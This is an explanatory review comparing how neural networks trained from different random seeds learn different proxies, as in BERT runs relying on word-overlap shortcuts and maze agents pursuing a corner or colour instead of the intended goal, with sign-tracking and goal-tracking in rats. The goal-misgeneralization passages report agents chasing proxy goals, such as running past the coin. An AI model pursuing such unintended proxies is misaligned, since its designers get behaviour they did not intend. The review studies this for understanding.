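# Seed-to-seed variation in the proxies neural networks learn, compared with sign-tracking and goal-tracking in rats

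## The two kinds of individual difference and how to compare them

Two learners can go through the same training and reach the same score but follow different cues. This happens in artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. When researchers repeat a training procedure and change only its random elements, the resulting networks sometimes do equally well on ordinary tests but behave quite differently once conditions change. Rats trained in the same way can also differ. If a lever slides into a rat's chamber a few seconds before food drops into a nearby cup, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and handle it, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the cup.

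Whether these are the same sort of difference is an open question. No known study measures both, so any comparison has to draw on separate literatures, which use different measures and different criteria for what counts as an individual.

### The lever and the food cup

Individual differences in how animals respond to a food signal have been observed since at least 1937, when the psychologist Karl Zener rang a bell before feeding dogs that were free to move. Some dogs stepped towards the bell and then backed up to where they could eat. Others glanced at the bell and then stared at the food pan, and a few looked back and forth between the two. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) recounts Zener's findings and describes the procedure that has since become standard for rats. The procedure is a form of autoshaping,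 in which an animal comes to approach or handle a signal for food without being rewarded for doing so.

For a day or two, the rat collects pellets from a cup in the chamber wall, with the lever out of sight. It then has five daily sessions. At irregular intervals, averaging 90 seconds, a lever beside the cup slides into the chamber and a light comes on behind it. Eight seconds later, the lever withdraws, the light goes out, and one pellet drops into the cup. A session has 25 of these pairings and lasts a little under 40 minutes. The equipment counts each time the rat moves the lever, and a light beam across the mouth of the cup registers each time the rat puts its head in.

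The food pellet arrives on schedule whatever the rat does, whether it presses the lever sixty times, keeps its nose in the food cup or sits in a corner.

A sign-tracker, then, is an animal that mainly approaches and handles a cue that predicts food elsewhere. A goal-tracker is one that, on seeing the same cue, mainly goes to the place where the food will arrive. Intermediates do some of each, often within the same eight seconds. To put numbers on this, Meyer and colleagues devised the Pavlovian conditioned approach score, or PavCA index, which runs from -1 (only goal-tracking) to +1 (only sign-tracking). It is the mean of three quantities:

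- response bias: lever contacts minus cup entries, divided by the total of both;
- latency score: the average time to the first cup entry minus the average time to the first lever contact, divided by the eight seconds for which the lever is out;
- probability difference: the share of trials with at least one lever contact minus the share with at least one cup entry.

Researchers usually average the result over the last two days of training, when the animals' behavior has settled. The three quantities agree closely by then, but they can conflict. For example, a rat might touch the lever briefly as soon as it appears and spend the rest of the time at the cup. Its latency score would then indicate sign-tracking, while its response bias would indicate goal-tracking.

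Suppose a rat makes 60 lever contacts and 20 cup entries in a session. It takes an average of 2 seconds to reach the lever and 6 seconds to reach the cup. It contacts the lever on 90% of trials and enters the cup on 50%. Its response bias is (60 − 20) / 80 = 0.5, its latency score is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5, and its probability difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The mean of these three scores is about 0.47.

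Meyer and colleagues put the boundaries at -0.5 and +0.5, which makes that rat an intermediate. They chose these values because, in a subset of 370 rats, those beyond the boundaries made only one of the two responses, and not both, on more than half of their trials. But they also called the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary", and other laboratories have used different ones. *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control*, a study of the brain circuits behind the two behaviours, uses 0.30, which would make the same rat a sign-tracker. That study leaves out intermediates, so with the stricter boundary it would have excluded the rat. *Dorsomedial Striatum (DMS) CB1R Signaling Promotes Pavlovian Devaluation Sensitivity* uses 0.33 and merges intermediates with goal-trackers, so a rat scoring +0.3, with a mild preference for the lever, is grouped with the goal-trackers.

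Godin and Huppé-Gourgues (2025), in *Behavior classification*, list 0.3, 0.33, 0.4 and 0.5 as common cut-offs and note that laboratories also disagree about which days to average. They propose deriving the cut-offs from the distribution of scores in each sample. That is more objective in one sense, but it makes a rat's label depend partly on which other rats were in the experiment. The score is safer to reason about than the label. *Beyond dopamine*, a review by Datta, Datta and colleagues (2026), uses the labels throughout but still places intermediates along a continuum between sign-trackers and goal-trackers.

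### Seeds, runs and proxies

A neural network's weights usually start at random values, and its training examples usually arrive in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these and other random choices in training, so an experimenter can change the seed while keeping the data, code and network design the same. One complete training from one seed is called a run, and the trained network it produces is the counterpart of one rat.

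Some earlier papers treat training runs as individuals. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020), a paper on using networks as models of human behaviour, suggests training several copies of one design from different starting weights to model differences between people. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image classifier in this way. All ten scored between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent, yet they differed substantially in how their deeper layers arranged the same thousand test images. This difference in internal organisation doesn't by itself show that any two of the networks relied on different cues. Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, used 200 networks with different starting weights as stand-ins for individual animals and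 found fast, slow and biased ones. However, those networks also differed in accuracy, while the question here is why learners that are equally good at a task behave differently.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top left corner of every training maze. A network that has learned to go to the cheese will then earn the same reward as one that has learned to go to the top left corner. For the second network, the corner is a proxy, meaning a feature that goes with reward (or with the correct label, in a classifier) during training and that the network comes to rely on, though it is not what the designer intended. The experimenter can find out which rule a network has learned by moving the cheese. A test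 like this, which separates cues that went together in training, is a probe, often called a stress test in machine-learning papers. In a well-known case from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game still ran to the end of the level, often skipping the coin, once the coin's position varied.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the distinction between training and probe precisely. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and a level is one maze layout. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If at least one of those policies falls short on the true goal, the level is distinguishing. The definition deliberately treats the two goals unequally, because it tests whether training on that level could ever penalise a proxy-follower.

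Training can still produce a policy that pursues the proxy when a few levels are distinguishing. If the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one. If one maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner, the corner-seeking policy comes within 0.001 of the best possible score, and a training procedure that stops anywhere within that margin may return it. This result doesn't show how often real training runs produce a corner-seeking policy.

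A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many networks that perform equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data but behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into wide use, and one of its simplest examples is an epidemic model with no neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day when β = 0.4 per day and D = 5 days, and also when β = 0.3 and D = 10. Both pairs therefore fit early case counts equally well, but under the standard equations about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the same time at the peak with the first pair, and about 30 per cent with the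 second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program began its search.

In a neural network, the seed corresponds to that starting value. D'Amour and colleagues found the same sensitivity in image and text classifiers. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an agent's preference between two features of a goal object can change when only the seed changes.

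Underspecification differs from a more familiar fault, in which the training data themselves favour the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carries extra information, since the doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. Every run therefore scores better in training by using the ink, and should fail in the same way when the ink is gone. In the underspecified case, where the cheese is always in the corner, a run scores no better by following the corner than by following the cheese.

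Researchers distinguish an underspecified training procedure from a uniform failure by comparing runs. If networks that performed alike in training behave differently on a probe, the procedure was underspecified. But if they behave alike on the probe, the procedure may still have been underspecified. Even when the training data allow either rule, every run might learn the corner rule because it is easier, and the result would look like a uniform failure.

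There is some evidence that ordinary training narrows the range of solutions in this way. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to studying rats and networks together, though it uses a listening task rather than levers and food cups. The rats all performed well but differed in how they combined three possible mechanisms for ignoring irrelevant sounds. The team could build artificial networks that covered the full range of combinations, but the usual training method, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error, produced networks in only one corner of that range. Changing the seed may therefore reveal less variety than the task permits.

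### Where the cases match and where they don't

In both rats and networks, reward does not determine which of the two behaviours the learner develops. A rat gets its pellet whether or not it touches the lever or enters the food cup, and the same was true in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, which used liquid sucrose as the reward. In the maze, the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker earn the same reward as long as the cheese stays in the corner. Something other than reward must explain the difference, such as the learner's initial state or how it learns.

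However, the networks and the rats differ in two ways that weaken the comparison. The simulated mouse has to reach the corner to earn any reward, so reward shapes nearly all of its behaviour and leaves open only whether it is pursuing the cheese or the corner, while the rat gets food even if it sits still. The lever and the food cup are also in different places from the beginning, so the rats' preferences show during training and researchers can calculate the PavCA index from ordinary training sessions, whereas the two kinds of network behave alike until someone moves the cheese away from the corner.

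Goal-tracking is a learned response to the lever just as much as sign-tracking is, so both kinds of rat have learned about the cue. Meyer and colleagues found that 51 rats that had received levers and pellets at unrelated times learned neither response. Ordinary goal-trackers entered the cup much more often while the lever was out than between trials.

Neither kind of rat is mistaken about where the food comes from. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating, reports that all the animals learn the link between lever and food equally well, whichever response they show. A network that runs past the cheese to an empty corner misses its reward, whereas a rat that presses the lever for eight seconds and then eats its pellet loses nothing. Calling the lever the rat's "proxy" therefore implies an error that the standard procedure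 doesn't show. A better analogue is a procedure in which approaching the cue can make the animal miss its food. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which pigeons kept walking to the far end of a long box to peck a lighted key, even when the detour made them miss the food at the other end.

Finally, two candidate proxies in a network need not divide into a "cue" and a "goal". In another of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the cheese sits on a dish during training, and a network that learns to seek the dish looks something like a sign-tracker. But the network that heads for the corner is going to the place where reward used to arrive, which is closer to what a goal-tracker does. With colour and shape, both candidates are properties of the same object, so neither label applies. "Sign-tracker" therefore does not always correspond to "network that learned the proxy".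 In both rats and networks, though, a population of learners receives the same training, and reward favours neither of two behaviours.

### Five tests

A likeness that general would fit a great many things, so the comparison needs narrower questions. These five can be put to rats and networks alike:

1. Do individuals fall into distinct types, or do they lie along a continuum?
2. Does an individual show the same preference when the experimenter tests it again?
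3. Does its preference on one probe carry over to other probes that use different cues?
4. Where does the difference come from, whether genes and upbringing in a rat or starting weights and data order in a network?
5. What happens to the preference when training continues or the conditions change?

Retesting a trained network differs from retesting a rat, which may learn something from every test. A network whose weights no longer change will usually do the same thing on an identical test, so an informative retest uses new mazes or images of the same kind and checks whether the differences between runs persist. Because the same rat cannot be raised twice, the sources of individual differences are much easier to study in networks, where an experimenter can repeat a run exactly or keep the starting weights and change only the order of the data.

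## Repeated training of image and text classifiers

The best-known early evidence that a seed can change which cue a network follows comes from a reading task. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text that researchers could adapt to their own tasks with further training, called fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same copy of BERT and the same examples. The seed changed only the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the examples.

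### One hundred copies of BERT

Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the network has to label the pair as entailment (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. For instance, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". In MNLI, the collection of examples that McCoy and colleagues used, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it. A network can therefore label many examples correctly by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

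That shortcut fails if the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis doesn't follow. HANS, a set of sentence pairs that includes many like this one, is used to test for the shortcut. A network that relied entirely on shared words would answer "entailment" every time and score zero on the pairs where that answer is wrong.

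On ordinary MNLI test examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples on average. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor"), their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The networks performed fairly consistently on five of HANS's six broad categories, but on the sixth, where the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow, scores ranged from 5 to 55 per cent.

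The runs differed in how heavily they relied on one cue, and hardly any were free of it, so they don't divide into networks that learned grammar and networks that learned a trick. The worst networks followed the shortcut almost without exception. The best still followed it on about a third of the subject-object swaps, so they got about two-thirds right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

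MNLI is not a perfect case of underspecification either. McCoy and colleagues found 526 ordinary test examples that all 100 networks got wrong, and some of these have many shared words but no entailment. The shortcut therefore causes some errors on data like the training data, just as a corner-seeking mouse would fail in a few mazes with the cheese away from the corner. These errors were evidently too few for training to remove the shortcut.

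McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is cleaner in this respect. It used 100 runs of each of six network designs, trained on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Some designs learned the same rule in every run. Others developed a strong preference for one rule in some runs and for the other rule in others, which is closer to what the rats do.

### Two basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the weights as well as the behaviour of the same 100 networks. They wanted to find out whether the scores, which ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, came from two types of network or formed one smooth spread.

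A network's weights are a long list of numbers, so one can treat each trained network as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. Two networks of the same design can then be mixed, weight by weight. If θ_A and θ_B are the two lists, the mixture is

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

and as α goes from 0 to 1 the mixture moves in a straight line from network B to network A. This is linear interpolation. At each step one can measure the mixture's loss, which is the error score that training tries to reduce. A basin is a region of weight space within which a straight line can join trained networks without the loss rising.

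Juneja and colleagues took the five networks that did best on the word-overlap pairs and the five that did worst. Mixtures of two good networks, or of two bad ones, had low loss at every point on the line between them. Between a good network and a bad one, there was a clear barrier of higher loss on ordinary MNLI examples. This was unexpected because earlier work on image classifiers had found that runs fine-tuned from the same pretrained network end up in the same basin.

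To sort all the networks, they needed a number for each pair. The height of the barrier between θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)],

where L is the loss. In words, it is the most by which the loss of the mixture exceeds a straight-line average of the losses at the two ends. The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, including stretches that begin and end partway along. Suppose the loss is 0.40 at both ends, dips to 0.30 a quarter of the way along, climbs back to 0.40 at the midpoint and dips to 0.30 again at three quarters. The barrier between the two ends is zero, because the loss never goes above 0.40. But there is a hill 0.10 high between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.10, and the two networks sit in separate hollows.

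Juneja and colleagues grouped the networks by convexity gap, using only ordinary MNLI data, and found two clusters. A network's position relative to the two clusters predicted its score on the word-overlap pairs far better than the sharpness of its loss minimum did. They also found such clusters on two other tasks, spotting duplicate questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical.

Networks in the smaller cluster treat a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster are sensitive to phrase structure, which helps them avoid the word-overlap error, but they tend to treat any complete clause inside the premise as true. Given "If the artist slept, the actor ran", for example, they are liable to infer that the artist slept. The bag-of-words networks tend to do better on those pairs. This is probably the classifier result closest to sign-trackers and goal-trackers,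 because the two groups score about the same on the training task but behave differently.

It is less clear how distinct the groups are. Juneja and colleagues note that behaviour varies continuously with a network's position in its cluster, so a network near the edge of the structure-sensitive cluster behaves a little more like the bag-of-words networks than others in its cluster do. They also report that the clusters differ in their ordinary MNLI scores, so the two groups are only roughly equal on the training task. The difference can be at most 1.2 points, which is the gap between the best and worst of the 100 networks.

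More training doesn't necessarily move networks out of the shortcut cluster. Juneja and colleagues followed networks through fine-tuning on the duplicate-question task, where one cluster again ignores word order. Networks near the middle of either cluster moved further in as training went on, while shortcut networks near the boundary tended to drift towards the other cluster. A run's early connections to other runs may therefore indicate which strategy it will end up with, but Juneja and colleagues showed this pattern in completed runs, and forecasting a new run is harder.

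A newer experiment with image networks also suggests that training history has lasting effects. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. After 10,000 shared updates, both networks scored about 98.5 per cent, and their scores differed by an average of a quarter of a percentage point. They still disagreed on 2.7 per cent of images, and a measure of how much their internal organisation differed stayed well above zero.

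In BERT, the two strategies diverge in the later layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 networks on the word-overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Joins in the first three quarters of the layers barely reduced accuracy. Later joins reduced it markedly if the two networks came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. This pattern appeared on ordinary MNLI examples, so someone with access to the networks' internals can detect the difference without a probe.

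The ten image classifiers that Mehrer and colleagues trained also differed more from one another in deeper layers. In the last layer, two of those networks shared only 44 per cent of the variance in the distances between test images, about as little as networks trained on entirely different photographs of the same categories. The centres of the categories were arranged similarly across networks, and the differences were mostly in the positions of individual images within a category. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports similar internal variation across thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks.

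### Photographs, retinas and skin

The BERT results cover only one model and one sentence-pair task. D'Amour and colleagues compared repeated runs in the same way on a range of other systems.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A much larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images and then fine-tuned 30 times, did far better on nearly everything. Yet the standard deviation of its scores was 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast, compared with 0.09 on normal ones.

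These image probes are less specific than HANS. A low score on the subject-object swaps points to a particular shortcut, because that shortcut gives the wrong answer on them. On pixelated photographs, a low score shows only that the network depended on something that pixelation destroys.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera, and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy varied more between runs on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, and scores vary more by chance on a smaller test. A statistical comparison that allowed for this still favoured a real difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave about equally reliable probabilities of disease on all four familiar cameras, but their probabilities were wrong in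 visibly different ways on the fifth.

Ten networks for classifying skin conditions gave a weaker result. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than over the whole test set, so the accuracy gap an auditor found between patients could depend on which network they received. To test whether the groups' small size explained this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels many times and recalculated the spread. Two skin types had a conspicuous spread. Shuffling produced as much variation fairly often for one (p = 0.29) but seldom for the other (p = 0.03). The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and one result at 0.03 among four skin types tested is weak evidence.

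### Lucky seeds

The same doubt applies to any seed that seems to do well. It may have produced a better network, or the test images may have happened to suit that network. Jordan (2023) tried to separate these two explanations in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*.

He mainly used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories with 10,000 test images. He trained 60,000 networks, identical except for the seed, for 64 passes through the training data. Their accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart. He then split the test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves. If some seeds really produce better networks, the networks that beat the average on one half should also beat it on the other.

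The top quarter of networks on the first half of the test set scored only 0.02 points above average on the second half, and the best network on the first half scored no better than average on the second. After only four passes through the training data, networks' scores on the two halves had agreed well, so real differences in quality exist early in training and then mostly disappear.

Psychologists use much the same check to see whether an animal's score reflects a lasting trait. If a rat's preference for the lever on Monday didn't predict its preference on Tuesday, "sign-tracker" would only describe how the rat behaved on one day. For a network, the check uses new images instead of a new day.

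Splitting the test in half gives a rough answer, and Jordan also derived an exact one. What he wanted was the distribution-wise variance, the part of the variation between runs that would remain if each network were tested on unlimited data. Suppose a fraction p of all runs misclassify a certain image. Across runs, the variance of that single right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p). If mistakes on different images are independent of one another, the variance of the error rate on n images is the sum of these terms divided by n². Any variance above that must come from runs that do better or worse on many images at once, which is what a better network would do. The estimate is therefore

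n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance expected from independent mistakes),

and Jordan proved that it is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average.

The observed standard deviation across the 60,000 networks was 0.149 points, and independent mistakes alone would produce 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points (Jordan's unrounded figures give 0.033). Only about a twentieth of the variance between runs therefore reflected real differences between the networks. Scores on a second set of 10,000 images would correlate with scores on the first at about 0.05 (the test's reliability, in psychologists' terms), which is too low to treat a network's score as a trait.

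Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet on ImageNet and tested them on the usual test photographs and on collections that differ from the training data. He also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

| Network | Test data | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | CIFAR-10, ordinary test | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ordinary test | 0.034 |
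| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-V2, new photographs meant to match the originals | 0.071 |
| ResNet-18 | ObjectNet, objects in varied settings and positions | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-Sketch, drawings of the same categories | 0.257 |
| BERT-base | Paraphrases, ordinary test | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | Paraphrases, ordinary test | 2.08 |

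On ordinary photographs, the ResNets are practically interchangeable. On the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, the real standard deviation in accuracy is a quarter of a point, more than seven times as large, and Jordan calculates that any 50 runs will on average include two that differ by more than a point. A seed's advantage on one batch of drawings persists on the next, as one would expect if networks had consistent individual differences that ordinary testing conceals. The spread is still much smaller than on the subject-object swaps, perhaps because nobody designed ImageNet-Sketch to set one cue against another.

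D'Amour and colleagues had already reached a similar result by a different method. They compared the variation among their 50 ResNets with the variation expected if mistakes were distributed randomly across the networks. The observed variation was about as large as expected on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.20), but clearly larger on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

The BERT rows need more careful interpretation because neither involves a probe. BERT-base resembles the image classifiers, in that very little of the 0.80-point standard deviation in its scores was real. For BERT-large, nearly all of the 2.24-point standard deviation was real, giving a reliability of about 0.86. But fine-tuning BERT-large is notoriously unstable, and accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. A good BERT-large seed is mostly one whose training run didn't fail. The seeds therefore show a lasting difference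 in competence, unlike sign-trackers and goal-trackers, which all receive their food pellets.

Jordan's reasoning also applies to the 100 BERTs of McCoy and colleagues, which were the smaller, more stable size. Two of those networks gave different labels to 6.9 per cent of the 9,815 ordinary test examples. If such disagreements were independent, the scores would have a standard deviation of at most √(0.069 / (2 × 9,815)), or about 0.19 percentage points, and 100 scores would typically cover a range of about 0.9 points. The actual range was 1.2 points. Most of the variation on the ordinary test could therefore be luck, and the small difference between clusters that Juneja and colleagues reported could account for some of the rest. Luck of that sort could not explain the range of 0 to 66 per cent seen outside the ordinary test.

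### From one probe to another

A run's stable preference may not extend to other shortcuts. Most of the evidence suggests that runs that resist one shortcut do not consistently resist the rest. If they did, networks could be described as generally careful or careless, and a single probe would be enough to tell which kind a run had produced.

D'Amour and colleagues compared their ResNets' scores on different kinds of image corruption and found no correlations distinguishable from zero. With only 50 networks, this result rules out strong correlations but not modest ones. Their language experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-large on MNLI and evaluated each on HANS and eleven other tests, some of which add spelling errors or irrelevant phrases to the sentences. Rank correlations between HANS and the other tests lay between −0.1 and 0.2, and even the test named "word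 overlap" reached only 0.2.

Scores correlated only between tests that had something obvious in common. Scores on misspelled sentences from familiar kinds of writing correlated at 0.8 with scores on misspelled sentences from unfamiliar kinds. Scores on two tests that add a meaningless clause, such as "and true is true", to the hypothesis correlated at 0.4 to 0.5.

Jordan found much the same with 1,000 image classifiers, enough to detect weak relationships. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was somewhat correlated with accuracy on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14, a correlation of about 0.37), and both collections contain many drawings. Every other pair of collections had an R² below 0.01, including ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet (R² = 0.001).

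So a run seems to have many separate leanings, each of which shows up on probes that involve the same cue. The two BERT basins also fit this pattern. Their networks differ in how they use sentence structure, and this one difference shifts the scores on two probes in opposite directions.

Accuracy on the ordinary test is also a poor guide to how a network will do elsewhere. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 networks, the rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue more generally that accuracy on data like the training data can't identify the network that will do best on other data unless one adds assumptions about the task. They also warn that different starting weights don't always produce clearly different networks. To get variety, they trained several networks together and penalised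 them for responding to the same features. Some of these networks gave the same answers to questions about a picture while relying on different parts of it.

### Which seed matters

McCoy and colleagues started from the same pretrained BERT each time, so all their variation came from fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues varied both stages by pretraining BERT-large five times with different seeds, then fine-tuning each resulting model 20 times on each task.

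One of their probes tested for gender stereotypes. They trained the networks to rate how similar two sentences are, then compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. They measured how closely each network's ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 in some runs and 0.7 in others. On a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. Networks that shared a pretraining seed tended to resemble one another, especially on the pronoun task.

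Twenty fine-tunings of a single pretrained BERT differed in their similarity ratings, and the strongest pattern in these differences accounted for 22 per cent of the variation. At its extremes, the pattern matched gender stereotypes about jobs. Networks at one end treated "man" and "nurse" as a near contradiction, while those at the other end did not. The networks varied gradually along this dimension, with nothing to suggest two types.

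To compare the two stages, D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic for each probe, which compares the variance between pretraining groups with the variance within them. It was 4.95 for HANS, 7.91 for stereotypes in the pronoun task, 9.66 for stereotypes in the similarity task and 25.11 for misspelled sentences of a familiar kind. F grows with the number of runs in each group, so a high value does not by itself show that pretraining dominates. With 20 runs per group, the share of the variance that comes from the pretraining seed is roughly (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20), or about 16 per cent for HANS, 26 and 30 per cent for the two stereotype probes, and 55 per cent for the misspelled sentences.

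By this calculation, the fine-tuning seed accounts for more of the variation than the pretraining seed on every probe except the misspelled sentences. The shares are rough because five pretraining runs are too few to estimate a variance precisely. Still, the pretraining seed has an effect that remains after fine-tuning, and an experiment can't detect it if every run starts from the same pretrained model.

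Within a single stage, asking which random element is responsible may not make much sense. In Jordan's longer CIFAR-10 runs, changing only the starting weights or only the data order made test scores vary as much as changing everything, because even a tiny change to one starting weight was enough to alter the course of training.

### Networks and people

None of these experiments involved living learners, but a few recent ones have compared repeated training runs with human volunteers. Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, used data from 36 people sorting objects into 16 categories, 60 people recognising digits, and 20 people judging which of two ways a striped patch was tilted. For each task, they trained as many copies of a network as there were people, changing only the starting weights, until the copies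 reached similar accuracy, and then tested them on new images.

The copies differed in accuracy, confidence, speed and bias towards particular answers. Some were reliably better than others or had consistent biases, as some people do. Fung and colleagues also correlated the responses of each pair of copies, image by image. The average correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on the measure and task.

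That seems to conflict with Jordan, who found almost no real difference in quality between fully trained runs. The two studies measured different things, which explains part of the conflict. Two networks can be equally accurate overall and still make mistakes on different images, which lowers the correlation between them without making either one better. A low correlation doesn't show that each network has a stable character either, since independent mistakes would also produce it. The claim that some copies are reliably better is harder to reconcile with Jordan's result, unless the new images differed enough from the training images to bring out the kind of variation he saw on drawings.

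*Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks*, a further study of the digit task, comes closer to testing for stable character. It matched copies of three network designs to the 60 people. A copy that resembled a particular person on one measure, such as accuracy, also tended to resemble that person on the others, such as confidence or response time. This should not happen if the resemblance were an accident of a single measure. Using the matches also improved predictions of each person's responses. However, the matched people and networks could still share something quite simple, such as trouble with the same badly written digits, and the result doesn't identify a cue that both follow.

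*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) directly examined the strategies people and small networks used while learning a task that combined a rule with exceptions. Both had the same number of trials, with feedback after each one. The researchers sorted each person and network by the strategy it seemed to be using at each stage. The proportions were very similar, and they matched best when the people and networks had followed the same curriculum. This shows that a task can divide people and networks in similar proportions, but it doesn't match individual networks to individual people or show that the same thing divides both groups.

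## Repeated training of reward-seeking agents in mazes and games

An agent, a network that chooses moves in a simulated world, is a closer counterpart to a rat than a classifier is, because a classifier only attaches labels. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights so that it earns more reward. On a probe, the agent's route shows which cue it follows.

One well-known test of this kind seemed to show little variation between agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem, which had the right colour, and a red line, which had the right shape. Leaving out the mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The team reports that the behaviour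 in its experiments was consistent across several seeds. On that evidence, agents of this design favour colour over shape.

### A smaller maze and a hundred seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test this. They first looked for faults in the original test. The agent receives a 64×64-pixel image, shrunk from 512×512. In the mazes they sampled, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so an agent that went to the gem often had no visible line to go to instead.

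They redrew both objects in pure colours that survived the shrinking. Every maze was now five squares by five, with no dead ends, so an agent could reach either object without crossing the other. Reaching either one ended the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to repeat it 100 times for each condition. Only the seed differed between repeats, and all the agents faced the same 1,000 new mazes in each test.

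Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured average episode length and preference. Average episode length shows whether an agent can still find its way. A trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps, while one moving at random takes about 96. Preference is the share of mazes in which the agent reaches a given object before the other.

Even an agent that is heading for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. To measure how often, the researchers tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time on its way to the line. They therefore count choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as full preference. By the same reasoning, 20 per cent is full preference for the other object and 50 per cent is no preference. (The 89 per cent in the original test left out forced crossings, so it isn't directly comparable.)

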